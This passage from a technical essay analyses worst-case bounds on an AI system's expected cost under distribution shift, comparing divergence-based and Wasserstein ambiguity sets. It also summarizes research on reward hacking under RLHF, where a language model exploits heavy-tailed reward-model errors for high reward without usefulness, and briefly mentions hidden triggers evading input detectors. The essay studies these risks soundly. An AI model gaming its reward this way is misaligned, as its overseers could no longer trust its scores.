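| Reverse contamination | ε = 0.01 | 1.01 | A limit on the density ratio |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 101 | The variance of the cost under P |
| KL | 0.01 | about 1,572 | An exponential average of the cost under P |
| Contamination | ε = 0.01 | about 10,001 | Nothing |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 10,001 | Nothing |
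| Hellinger | H = 0.1 | about 20,180 | Nothing |

The radii in this table are in different units, so 0.01 on one scale describes a different amount of change from 0.01 on another, and the table should not be read as ranking the measures from optimistic to pessimistic. For example, when the sentiment classifier moves from a platform with 10% ironic posts to one with 50%, the shift has a total variation distance of 0.4, a KL divergence of 0.51, a chi-squared divergence of 1.78 and a Hellinger distance of 0.32. Covering the same shift requires a level of 0.44 for contamination and 0.8 for reverse contamination. With these radii, all six bounds equal 3, the classifier's actual expected cost on the new platform.

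Even two divergences from the same family can have different scales. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a standard way to choose the radius when the evaluator is uncertain only about P, which they estimate from n observations. The radius is φ''(1)/(2n) times a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, where φ''(1) is the curvature of φ at 1, equal to 2 for chi-squared divergence and 1 for KL divergence. With 10,000 observations, two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, the same data give a chi-squared radius of about 0.00038 and a KL radius of about 0.00019.

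Those radii represent sampling error and shrink towards zero as n grows. They do not measure how far Q may be from P, so an evaluator who wants the radius to cover deployment needs other evidence to choose it.

### When the test failure rate is zero

In the version of the running example where the developers have fixed every failure under P, an allowed input outside P's support can still cause a failure. The next table gives the bounds for this system and for one that fails on one test input in a billion, using the same radii as before.

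| Ambiguity set | Test failure rate of one in a billion | Test failure rate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse contamination | 0.001 | 0 |
| Chi-squared | about 3.2 | 0 |
| KL | about 795 | 0 |
| Total variation, restricted to inputs that P can produce | about 10,000 | 0 |
| Contamination | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total variation | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hellinger | about 19,910 | 19,900 |

The zeros arise because the sets in the first four rows contain no distribution that gives the remaining failure any probability, so the system may still cause harm. If P(x) = 0, a limit on the density ratio requires Q(x) = 0 too. Chi-squared and KL divergence have no such explicit rule, but they are infinite whenever Q gives any probability to an input that P cannot produce, so no finite radius allows such a Q.

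The split comes from how φ behaves for large ratios. When P(x) = 0 the ratio has no finite value, and by the usual convention x contributes Q(x) times the limit of φ(s)/s as s grows. For chi-squared divergence φ(s)/s grows about as fast as s, and for KL divergence about as fast as ln s, so the contribution is infinite in both cases. For total variation and squared Hellinger distance the limit is ½, so the contribution is finite and any positive radius allows some probability on new inputs.

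In the duality theorem this limit, call it g, decides whether the supremum matters. The theorem expresses the worst-case expected cost as a minimum over two numbers, λ₀ and λ, which must satisfy

λ₀ + λ · g ≥ sup c

If g is infinite, any positive λ meets this condition, so the supremum has no effect on the answer. If g is finite, the supremum limits how small the answer can be. Explicitly excluding new inputs replaces the supremum with the essential supremum, so the restricted total variation set also gives zero.

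The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) describes whether an ambiguity set can "pop" or "suppress" scenarios. It can pop a scenario if the worst distribution may give it positive probability when its original probability was zero, and suppress a scenario if the worst distribution may reduce its probability from positive to zero. Total variation can do both, while KL divergence can only suppress. Popping is the property that matters for a safety bound, because suppressing a dangerous input would never increase the expected cost.

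The order of the arguments can matter as much as the choice of measure. KL divergence is not symmetric, and averaging ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over test inputs instead keeps it finite even when Q includes inputs that have zero probability under P. For a system that never fails on P, the worst Q within a reversed KL divergence of 0.01 can place probability 1 − e^(−0.01) on a failure, and the bound is about 9,950 instead of 0. Kuhn and colleagues call the set of distributions within such a radius a likelihood ambiguity set. A report that gives only "a KL radius of 0.01" therefore doesn't show whether the bound covers unseen failures.

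### Failures that P can produce but testing did not find

A probability of exactly zero may be rare. A language model's test distribution, for example, might give every possible text some tiny probability, so no finite input would lie outside its support. Chi-squared and KL sets would then formally include deployments with any kind of failure.

The objection is correct, but the radius needed to cover such a deployment can be very large. Suppose an input has a test probability of one in a billion and users send it 1% of the time. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, and the density ratio is ten million. KL divergence grows much more slowly and is only about 0.15. But to choose a large enough radius under any of these measures, evaluators would have to know how rare the input is in testing, and they cannot tell from a clean test record whether its probability is one in a billion or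 one in a trillion.

Under the restricted total variation set, the bound is 10,000 when the test failure rate is one in a billion. It stays at about 10,000 for any smaller positive rate, but it is 0 when the rate is exactly zero. An evaluator cannot determine from any finite test whether the rate is zero or just very small.

Many applications also centre the ambiguity set on the recorded test inputs. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan count direct use of the data as an advantage of divergence-based sets, with only the observed or chosen scenarios entering the calculation. This is convenient for planning against known scenarios, but an evaluator of rare failures then considers only distributions that give unrecorded inputs probability zero. In the running example, a test of a million inputs has about a 37% chance of missing every failure. The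 KL bound computed from a record with no failures is 0, whereas the bound centred on the true P is 1,572.

A more careful evaluator would use a clean record to bound the test failure rate. After a million tests without a failure, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that this rate is at most about three in a million. At a radius of 0.01, inserting this rate gives bounds of about 3.03 for reverse contamination, 176 for chi-squared and 1,840 for KL. These are valid certificates if the deployment distribution belongs to the set. More testing lowers these bounds, though it could not lower the tail term. The KL bound falls slowly, however, and a billion clean tests would reduce it only to about 860.

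An ambiguity set can also treat familiar and rare events separately. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) uses a divergence radius for ordinary scenarios and explicit bounds on the probabilities of rare ones. Suppose an evaluator applies this idea to the system with no failures under P, and assumes that at most one deployment input in a thousand belongs to a rare group on which the system might fail. The familiar inputs then contribute 0 to the bound on expected cost, and the rare ones contribute up to 1,000. The second figure is again a share of inputs multiplied by the largest cost, so the divergence radius does not affect it.

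Chi-squared and KL divergence are still suitable for describing a change in the mix of familiar inputs. For example, they suit a company that has tested its software in all the weather conditions its customers will meet but does not know how often each will occur. It would be a mistake to present the resulting number as protection against conditions that the tests left out.

### Wasserstein distance

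All the sets above are defined by comparing the probabilities of individual inputs, regardless of how similar those inputs are. An image with one altered pixel therefore counts as just as new as an image of another planet. Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity by using a distance d(x, y) between inputs, which the evaluator has to choose.

Kuhn and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance with piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each input to each other input to turn P into Q. The Wasserstein distance of order 1, the most common version in the field, is the smallest average distance that probability travels under any such plan. A distance of 0.01 allows every input to shift by 0.01, or 1% of inputs by 1, or one input in ten thousand by 100.

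To bound the cost, one needs to know how fast it can change. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

holds for every pair of inputs. Carrying probability over a distance t then raises its cost by at most L · t. If the average distance is at most r, the average cost rises by at most L · r, so

C(Q) ≤ C(P) + r · L

This bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the cost instead of its supremum. Suppose the cost of a driverless car's mistakes rises by at most 50 for each unit of fog density. If r = 0.01 and only fog changes, the shift can add at most 0.5 to the expected cost, even if the fog is denser than any in the tests.

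Kuhn and colleagues prove that this bound is the exact worst case when the cost is convex and an input can be any list of real numbers. In their proof, they move a small fraction q of the probability a distance r/q in the direction in which the cost rises fastest. As q shrinks, this distance grows and the expected cost approaches C(P) + r · L, though usually no single distribution reaches it.

The Lipschitz constant can distinguish system A from system B when the test record cannot. Only B fails on the input z. If z lies at distance d from an input that both systems handle without harm, B's Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000,000/d. An evaluator who proves that the system's constant is lower than this has ruled out B without testing z. If the constant is proven to be at most 1,000, for example, a failure of this size would have to be at least 1,000 units away from every harmless input. The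 proof has to come from the structure of the system, not from test results.

### Costs that jump at a threshold

Many failures are abrupt. A payment goes to the right account or the wrong one, and a car's software recognises an obstacle or misses it. If inputs vary continuously and the cost jumps from 0 to 1,000,000 at some boundary, two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close. No finite L then satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so the bound C(P) + r · L is infinite.

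Suppose that an obstacle detector works whenever the fog density is below 1 and fails above it, and that the test densities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the detector passes every test. The worst Q is the test distribution with the foggiest inputs moved just past the threshold. Moving a share s of the inputs requires an average shift of s/2, which uses s²/2 of the radius. With r = 0.01, s can be about 14%, and the worst-case expected cost is about 141,000. Total variation at the same radius gives only 10,000, because it counts a tiny change in fog density the same as a large one.

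Replacing the jump with a steep slope helps little. If the cost climbs from 0 to 1,000,000 over a range of 0.001, the Lipschitz constant L is a billion and r · L is 10,000,000, ten times the largest possible cost. The Lipschitz bound improves on assuming the largest possible cost for every input only if L is below about sup c divided by r, which is 100 million here.

A gap between the test inputs and the failures can rescue the bound. Suppose that every harmless test input is at distance d or more from the nearest failure. Moving a share m of the probability to a failure then uses at least m · d of the radius, so m is at most r/d. In other words, failures at distance d can receive up to r/d of the mass. Adding the failures that testing already produces gives, for the running example,

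worst-case expected cost ≤ 1 + 1,000,000 · r/d

as long as this is below 1,000,000. If d is the exact distance from every harmless test input to its nearest failure, the bound is the true worst case.

With r = 0.01, the bound is 1,001 for failures at distance 10, 10,001 at distance 1, and 100,001 at distance 0.1. At distance 0.01, the worst Q can move every input to a failure, so the bound is the full 1,000,000. For a system with a test failure rate of zero, these figures fall by at most 1. Wasserstein sets therefore admit new inputs, but limit their share more tightly the farther away they are.

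The same result follows from the general formula of Kuhn and colleagues, which does not require a Lipschitz constant. It gives the worst-case expected cost as the smallest value, over λ ≥ 0, of

λ · r + average under P of the largest value of c(z) − λ · d(z, x) over all inputs z

We can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance. When λ is 1,000,000/d, the penalty for moving a harmless test input to a failure is at least as large as the resulting increase in cost. The second term is then the expected test cost of 1, and the first is 1,000,000 · r/d. The ratio 1,000,000/d replaces the Lipschitz constant, but it describes only the slope between the test inputs and the failures.

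The difficulty is now finding d, the distance to an unseen failure. A test record contains the costs of the tested inputs but not the distances to undiscovered failures. Searching around the test inputs can show that a failure is close, but finding none does not prove that none exists. As d approaches zero, the bound approaches the supremum of the cost.

### Choosing what counts as near

The choice of distance between inputs is itself an assumption, and the right choice for text is not obvious. One option is to count the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Any two different texts are at least one edit apart, so the Lipschitz constant is at most sup c. If one edit can turn a harmless prompt into a catastrophic one, the constant equals sup c and the bound is C(P) + r · sup c. In the running example, an average shift of 0.01 edits per prompt again gives a bound of 10,001,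 and real prompts differ from test prompts by many more edits than that. A smaller constant will probably be hard to justify for a language model, because its behaviour can depend strongly on wording.

Total variation is an extreme case of the same construction. If any two different inputs are a distance of 1 apart, however similar they are, the smallest average distance that any transport plan can achieve is exactly the total variation distance. All unseen failures are then equally close, and the limit r/d becomes r.

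Other versions of Wasserstein distance penalise long moves more heavily. The version of order 2 uses the square root of the average squared distance, so failures at distance d can receive at most r²/d² of the mass. For r = 0.01 and d = 1 this is one in ten thousand, and the bound for the running example falls from 10,001 to 101. The version of infinite order lets each input move by at most r. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case expected cost is then the average under P after each input's cost is replaced by the largest cost within distance r of it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed examples, uses the same replacement.

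An infinite-order bound can be zero for a system that fails catastrophically on an allowed input, if that input is more than r away from everything P produces. Like the KL bound, it then leaves out the unseen failure, but because of the input's distance rather than its zero probability. This may be the right restriction for small disturbances such as camera noise, but it does not cover a European traffic-sign detector shown a Chinese sign.

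The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines the two ideas. Within radius r, nearly every input may move by up to r, and a share r of the inputs may go anywhere. Let c_r(x) be the largest cost within distance r of x. The worst-case expected cost is

r · sup c + (1−r) · (average of c_r over its worst 1−r fraction of test cases)

This is the total variation formula with c_r in place of c in the second term. Proving that the system behaves well near every test input lowers that term but does not change r · sup c.

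## Keeping the bound finite when costs have no known maximum

In the running example, no failure costs more than 1,000,000. Many harms have no such limit, or none known in advance. A trading agent might lose as much as its owners can borrow, and a faulty medical recommendation might reach any number of patients. The contamination bound is infinite for such costs, so a finite bound requires a further assumption.

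Suppose that ε = 0.01 and someone proposes a bound of 5,000. If costs have no limit, some allowed input costs more than 500,000, and an R that always produces that input gives an expected cost above 5,000. The same argument rules out any other finite bound and works for any ε above zero. As Chen and colleagues point out, it also applies to every ambiguity set that contains the contamination set, such as total variation. An evaluator who knows that a maximum exists but cannot put a number on it has the same problem.

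Replacing the supremum with the largest cost in a sample of inputs gives a finite result, but that result depends on the sample size. Suppose costs follow a power law, so a test cost exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average cost is then 1.5, but the largest of 1,000 test costs will be roughly 10, and the largest of a billion roughly 1,000. Chen and colleagues find the same problem in their inventory example, where the costs are 3 and 8 per unit. Whatever the seller orders, the largest cost over a list of demand scenarios is at least 24/11 times the gap between the highest and lowest demand for any one item. If demand has no upper limit, this gap keeps growing as the seller draws more scenarios.

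### What the other sets need

Some of the other ambiguity sets still give finite bounds if large costs are rare enough under P. Reverse contamination needs only a finite mean, because it limits the density ratio to 1/(1−ε) and so C(Q) cannot exceed C(P)/(1−ε). Chi-squared divergence needs a finite variance, because its bound contains the standard deviation of the cost. KL divergence needs a finite exponential moment, meaning the average of e^(c(x)/λ) under P is finite for at least one positive λ. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if, roughly, this average is infinite for every positive λ, as it is for all power laws.

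The next table gives the worst-case expected cost for three distributions of test costs, with a level or radius of 0.01 in every column.

| Probability that a test cost exceeds t | Mean | Reverse contamination | Chi-squared | KL | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−t/1.5) | 1.5 | 1.515 | 1.65 | about 1.72 | infinite |
| 1/t³ | 1.5 | 1.505 | 1.59 | infinite | infinite |
| 1/t^1.5 | 3 | 3.02 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

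An evaluator cannot tell from test results which row applies, because the rows differ in how often costs exceed the largest one recorded. Any finite record has a finite mean, variance and exponential moment, so a bound computed from it is finite even if the true bound is infinite. As Chen and colleagues describe, when the KL bound is computed from n equally weighted recorded costs, Q can put all its probability on the largest cost once the radius reaches ln n. Increasing the radius further leaves the bound equal to that cost.

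Chen and colleagues' inventory experiment used demand with a power-law tail, so the true KL bound was infinite at every radius above zero. The KL methods in the comparison still produced orders because they worked from samples. One of them produced worse orders at large radii when it had more samples. Chen and colleagues explain that rare extreme demands dominate the exponential average, and a larger sample is more likely to contain some.

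### A small KL shift with an unlimited effect

The infinite entry for KL divergence can seem surprising, since a radius of 0.01 allows only a slight change of distribution. Take the power law in which a test cost exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Pick a large threshold t, and let Q raise the total probability of costs above t from 1/t³ to 1,000/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. Costs above t average 1.5t, so they now contribute 1,500 to the expected cost, whatever t is. The KL divergence of this shift is about

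(1,000/t) · (ln(1,000 · t²) − 1)

which falls towards zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than t.

| Threshold t | Test probability above t | Deployment probability above t | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 10⁷ | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0038 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00043 |

In every row the expected cost rises from 1.5 to about 1,500. Using 1,000,000/t instead of 1,000/t would raise it to about 1.5 million, and a larger t would again make the divergence as small as desired. A limit on chi-squared divergence excludes these shifts, because that divergence is about 10¹³ for the second row.

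No test could check whether a power law still holds for costs so large that their probability is 10⁻²¹. The infinite KL bound therefore depends on extrapolation, as does any finite KL bound that assumes the probability of large costs falls faster than a power law.

The construction follows a proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) that covers every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. The paper also proves that if the distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence does limit the mean. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements, then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the model they started with. The penalty is meant to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

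The mathematics is the same here, although the large values are rewards that training maximizes rather than costs under a worst-case Q. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero, while its outputs are no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise usefulness without limit.

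Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Outputting the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. They add that errors are probably not independent of usefulness in practice, so light tails alone would not guarantee a good outcome. They claim only that the KL penalty does not rule out harmful low-KL solutions, not that training must find them.

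*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence of an order α above 1, which depends on the average of the density ratio raised to the power α. For α = 2, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence rules out unlimited reward inflation if the rewards have sub-Weibull tails, which can be heavy but fall faster than any power law. For a power-law tail, Hölder's inequality gives a finite bound if α is large enough, which for the 1/t³ tail means above 1.5.

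A Rényi or chi-squared set is therefore a reasonable choice when large costs are rare but do occur under P. Like a KL set, it still excludes every failure that has zero probability under P.

### Learning a region that holds most of the test distribution

Chen and colleagues keep Huber's contamination model but confine the contamination to the bulk set, the region that holds most of P's probability. They build this set from two separate parts of the data.

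They use the first part to define a score for how unusual an input is. By default, the score is the distance from the mean, measured relative to how widely the data spread in each direction, so the inputs below a given score form an ellipsoid. The second part sets the threshold. For any threshold, they count the share of these m held-out inputs whose scores are no higher. With confidence 1−δ, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that this share is within

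r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

of the true probability, at every threshold at once. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the share minus r is at least 1−γ, where γ is the largest probability under P that the region may leave outside.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and 95% confidence, r = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. This is the smallest γ the method can certify, because even a region containing all 1,000 inputs has a certified probability of only about 95.7%. To certify γ = 0.05, the region has to contain at least 993 of the 1,000 inputs.

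The inequality covers every threshold, but the evaluator needs only one. If the threshold is the largest of the 1,000 scores, the probability that more than a fraction γ of inputs falls outside the region is (1−γ)^1,000, which is 5% when γ is about 0.003. This direct calculation certifies a γ about 14 times smaller than the inequality does. It still takes three million inputs to certify that at most one in a million falls outside, compared with 1.8 trillion for the inequality. Chen and colleagues advise against using the largest score as the threshold, because a single extreme input then determines the region. This made the results unstable in their inventory experiment, and leaving about ten scores outside the region was enough to stabilize them.

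A region that includes everything within three standard deviations of the mean can exclude every input that P produces. Chen and colleagues give an example in which each input has ten measurements, of which one, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Each measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the limits are about ±0.95, and every possible input has a measurement outside them.

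### The certificate term by term

Inside the region B, the contamination can be arbitrary. The supremum over B is finite as long as the cost is bounded there, as the inventory cost is on any ellipsoid. Let Q(B) and R(B) be the probabilities that Q and R give to the region. Chen and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1−δ,

C(Q) ≤ (1−ε_B) · A + ε_B · S + M · T^(1/q)

Here A is the average cost inside the region under a fitted model of P, and S is the supremum of the cost inside the region. The weight ε_B is an effective contamination level, given by

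1 − ε_B = (1−κ) · (1 − ε · R(B)/Q(B))

The number κ measures how far the fitted model is from P inside the region, expressed as a contamination level. If the model is exact, κ is zero and ε_B is the contaminated share of the deployment inputs that fall inside B.

The last term covers the inputs outside. T is an upper limit on their probability in deployment:

T = (1−ε) · γ + ε · (1 − R(B))

The first part comes from P and the second from the contamination. M is the p-th root of the average of c(x)^p under Q, where p > 1 and q = p/(p−1). When p = 2, M is the root-mean-square cost in deployment, T^(1/q) is the square root of T, and the term follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how much any group of inputs can add to the expected cost.

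Suppose that A = 1, S = 100, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and κ = 0, and that every contaminated input falls outside the region and costs 500. The actual expected cost is about 6. The root-mean-square cost is about 50 and T is 0.0595, so the certificate gives roughly 1 + 50 × √0.0595, or 13. With γ = 0.003 it would give about 6.7. Most of the excess over the actual cost therefore comes from certifying the region with only 1,000 inputs.

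These numbers depend on knowing that M is 50. If the contaminated inputs cost 50,000 each, M is about 5,000 and the certificate gives a bound of about 1,200. An evaluator cannot use the test data to distinguish the two cases. An evaluator who knew M could use it as the bound without the region, because the average cost never exceeds the root-mean-square cost. When M is 50, the region gives a tighter bound than 50 but still requires knowing M.

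In the running example, suppose that the developers have fixed every failure under P, and that all contaminated inputs fall outside the region and cause failures. With ε = 0.01, M is 100,000, and for γ = 0.05 the last term is about 24,400, more than twice the ordinary tail term of 10,000. To calculate M, the evaluator would also need the failure rate in deployment, which is the quantity in question. A larger p does not avoid the problem. As p grows, M approaches the largest cost in deployment and the exponent 1/q approaches 1, so the term approaches the outside share multiplied by the largest cost.

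Without samples from deployment, the true contamination level, the share of the contamination that falls inside the region, and the deployment moment M are all unknown, so Chen and colleagues call the certificate a structural decomposition. Their diagnostic for the mismatch κ gives a lower limit, but a valid bound needs an upper one. If the evaluator uses the recorded inputs as the model of a continuous distribution, κ is 1, because the model gives positive probability to individual points that have probability zero under P. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating the records as a sample for estimating the average under P, which introduces sampling error.

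We also learn little about deployment from a moment condition. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments. For example, a root-mean-square cost of 50 could come from a cost of 500 on one input in a hundred or 50,000 on one in a million, with zero cost on the rest.

### The experiments

Chen and colleagues use the first two terms of the certificate as a training objective in all three of their experiments. In the inventory problem, demand for five items followed a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but no finite exponential moment. Each of 100 repetitions used 2,000 training samples, half of them to calibrate the region, and 500 test samples. The demand surges were centred six scale units above normal. Their method gave the best trade-off under contamination and took 1.3 seconds per run, compared with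 1.7 to 3.6 for the KL methods and 23.5 for a Wasserstein method designed to resist outliers. Its results hardly changed when the number of model samples rose from 25 to 4,900.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used a linear formula to predict Californian house prices from eight features. They trained it on the eastern half of the data, tested it on the westernmost 20%, and left out the 30% in between. The region combined an ellipsoid of features with a separate interval of prices, so that the relation between features and price could change. The next table gives the average errors over 100 repetitions.

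| Method | Mean absolute error | Average error on the worst 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-set method | $107,000 | $239,000 |
| Wasserstein | $123,000 | $265,000 |
| CVaR | $130,000 | $272,000 |
| Ordinary training on absolute error | $127,000 | $277,000 |

Part of this advantage seems to come from how each method's settings were tuned in the east. When Chen and colleagues instead gave each method the setting with the smallest tail error in the west, the mean errors were $93,000 for their method and $98,000 for Wasserstein. The recorded prices stop at $500,000, so the data contain no extreme prices.

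For the third experiment, they trained a linear classifier on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments for testing how well classifiers work across demographic groups. They divided the test comments into 16 overlapping groups by the identity mentioned and the correct label. Ordinary training gave 89.1% accuracy overall but only 2.2% in the worst group. GroupDRO, which trains for the worst mixture of known groups, gave 77.0% overall and 45.6% in the worst group. Adding the contamination term to GroupDRO raised these to 82.8% and 51.6%.

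Chen and colleagues set the contamination level in that last result to 0.45 because it gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. It is a training setting, not an estimate that 45% of future comments will be contaminated. They also replaced the supremum with a smooth approximation to the largest loss in each small batch of training examples. This makes training feasible, but the largest loss in a batch is not an upper bound on the loss over the region.

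The experiments give good evidence that the objective can produce better predictors when the data shift. They measure pricing errors, stock costs and misclassified comments, not catastrophic failures, and Chen and colleagues report no value of the certificate for any of the experiments. An improvement in the worst 2% of price predictions is little evidence about failures that occur once in a million inputs.

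### Capping costs or discarding the worst inputs

A simpler way to get a finite bound is to cap costs at some level K, so that any higher cost counts as K. The contamination bound then applies to the capped cost, with a tail term of at most ε · K. In the example where contaminated inputs cost 500, a cap of 100 gives a bound of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, although the actual expected cost is about 6. The bound is valid for the capped cost, but capping removes the difference between a cost of 100 and a cost of 50 million. By Markov's inequality, the bound also shows that at most about 2% of deployment inputs cost 100 or more.

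This loss matters most when someone uses the capped cost to choose or train a system. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped to a fixed range, which leaves it no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. They consider clipping less harmful when the score was never the true goal, as in the Atari games that researchers use to train agents. The loss does not occur when the cap reflects a real limit, such as an account balance.

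Another option is to discard a small fraction of the worst inputs. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, probabilistically robust learning, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022. It replaces the worst-case cost with a quantile, a level that the cost exceeds only on a chosen fraction of cases, and so lies between ordinary and adversarial training.

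If an evaluator replaced the supremum in the contamination bound with the 99.9th percentile of the test costs, that percentile would be 10 for the 1/t³ power law and 0 in the running example, where only one test input in a million causes a failure. Capping the costs would still count those failures, at a reduced cost, but the quantile ignores them. The discarded inputs are rare under P but need not be rare under R, so the quantile bound does not cover a deployment in which R consists of them.

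Dropping the last term of Chen and colleagues' certificate excludes a different group of catastrophes, those caused by inputs that look unusual enough to fall outside the region, however much they cost. A disaster caused by a familiar-looking input still counts toward the bound through S. For the contaminated inputs that cost 500, the first two terms give a bound of 1 because all of those inputs fall outside the region. That bound would be valid only if something blocked every input outside the region at no cost.

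## How large the contamination could be

Every contamination bound needs a value for ε, which test data cannot provide. Suppose two companies buy the same system and rely on the same test results. At the first company, users send only inputs like those in the tests, so ε is 0. At the second, 1% of inputs come from somewhere else. In the running example, the bound is 1 for the first company and about 10,001 for the second. Chen and colleagues make the same point about training data.

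Even if P and Q are both known, many values of ε fit, because any value above the smallest valid one is also valid. As with the sentiment classifier, the smallest valid ε is the largest fraction of its test probability that any group of inputs loses in deployment. If a group disappears entirely, ε is 1, even if the group made up only one in a thousand test inputs.

That last result comes from Huber's model and doesn't reflect a large change in expected cost, since losing a small group of harmless inputs barely changes it. The evaluator can remove the vanished group from the tests, or use total variation, which counts the loss as a tenth of a percentage point. The total variation distance never exceeds the smallest valid ε, so evidence of a large distance is also evidence of a large ε.

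### The break-even level

An evaluator who cannot estimate ε can still ask how large it may be before the bound exceeds a tolerable cost. Write μ for the expected test cost, M for the largest possible cost and b for the tolerated cost. The contamination bound is μ + ε · (M − μ). Setting it equal to b and solving for ε gives

ε = (b − μ) / (M − μ)

for any b between μ and M. If b is below μ, the system exceeds the tolerance even without contamination.

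In the running example, a tolerance of 2 gives a break-even level of 1/999,999, or about one in a million. Fixing every failure under P raises this only to two in a million. Lowering the maximum cost makes far more difference. If M were 10,000 and μ were still 1, the break-even level would be about one in ten thousand.

A standard of one in a million would allow only about one of the roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed to be of a kind that the tests did not represent. The evaluator also has to allow for uncertainty about μ. After a million tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on μ is about 3, which exceeds the tolerance. Ten million tests without a failure would lower that limit to 0.3 and allow an ε of 1.7 in a million.

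### How much shift a conclusion survives

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask a similar question about statistical findings: what is the smallest KL divergence at which an estimate, such as the effect of a treatment, falls to zero? The s-value is e^(−D), where D is that divergence. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a tiny shift could overturn the finding. For the average of a quantity Z, the s-value equals the minimum over λ of the average of e^(λZ).

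To apply this to a safety claim, let Z be c(x) − b. The average of Z reaches zero when the expected cost reaches the tolerance. The next table gives both measures for the running example.

| Tolerated cost b | Break-even ε | s-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9999996 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.9996 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 10 | 0.35 |

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should depend on the expected shift. With a threshold of 0.6, the claim would count as stable only for tolerances above about 51,700.

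Once the developers have fixed every failure under P, the two measures give opposite results. The s-value is 0 at every tolerance, its most reassuring value, because it covers only shifts among inputs that P can produce. But the break-even ε for a tolerance of 2 is still two in a million.

Anscombe's quartet, one of Gupta and Rothenhäusler's own examples, has the same weakness. It consists of four small data sets with nearly identical regression slopes and p-values, but their s-values range from 0 to 0.63. In the fourth, ten of the eleven points share one x-value, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh point. The data set's s-value is still 0 because no reweighting of those eleven points brings the slope to zero, although adding a new point in a different place could.

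The s-value is more useful for deciding what to measure next. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define versions that let only one variable's distribution change. If the claim about a driverless car has a high s-value for fog density and a low one for traffic, its developers should find out how foggy the new market is.

### Comparing deployment inputs with test inputs

Once a system is in use, even in a small trial, its operator can collect deployment inputs without grading the system's behaviour on them. If a group's share of inputs is lower in deployment than in testing, the proportional fall is a lower limit on ε, but sampling error makes small values hard to detect. For example, a fall in English inputs from 50% to 49.5% implies an ε of at least 0.01. Detecting that fall at two standard errors takes about 80,000 test inputs and as many deployment inputs. Detecting an ε of one in a million in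 the same way takes about eight trillion of each.

Counting unfamiliar inputs directly takes much less effort. If none of three million deployment inputs is unfamiliar, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at most one in a million is. But this requires a detector that recognises every unfamiliar input, and contaminated inputs could match the test inputs in every feature the detector measures, differing only in a hidden trigger. Comparing deployment inputs with test inputs therefore cannot show that ε is small without an assumption about the detector, although it can show that ε is large.

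Ungraded inputs also cannot reveal a change in the right answers, such as the one that the newspaper classifier meets when it moves abroad.

The sample may also leave out part of the deployment. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models. They note that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. If a claim covers the whole product, all of the excluded traffic could be contamination.

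### Measuring past shifts

A developer with several earlier releases can measure how much deployment differed from testing in each one. If the failure rate rose from a to b, ε must have been at least (b − a)/(1 − a), because the extra failures must have come from contaminated inputs. The largest miss in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, from 1.7 to 35.2 cases per 100,000, therefore implies an ε of at least one in 3,000. In the running example, that much contamination would give a tail term of 335. This ε, which arose in an ordinary release, is hundreds of times larger than the break-even level for a tolerance of 2.

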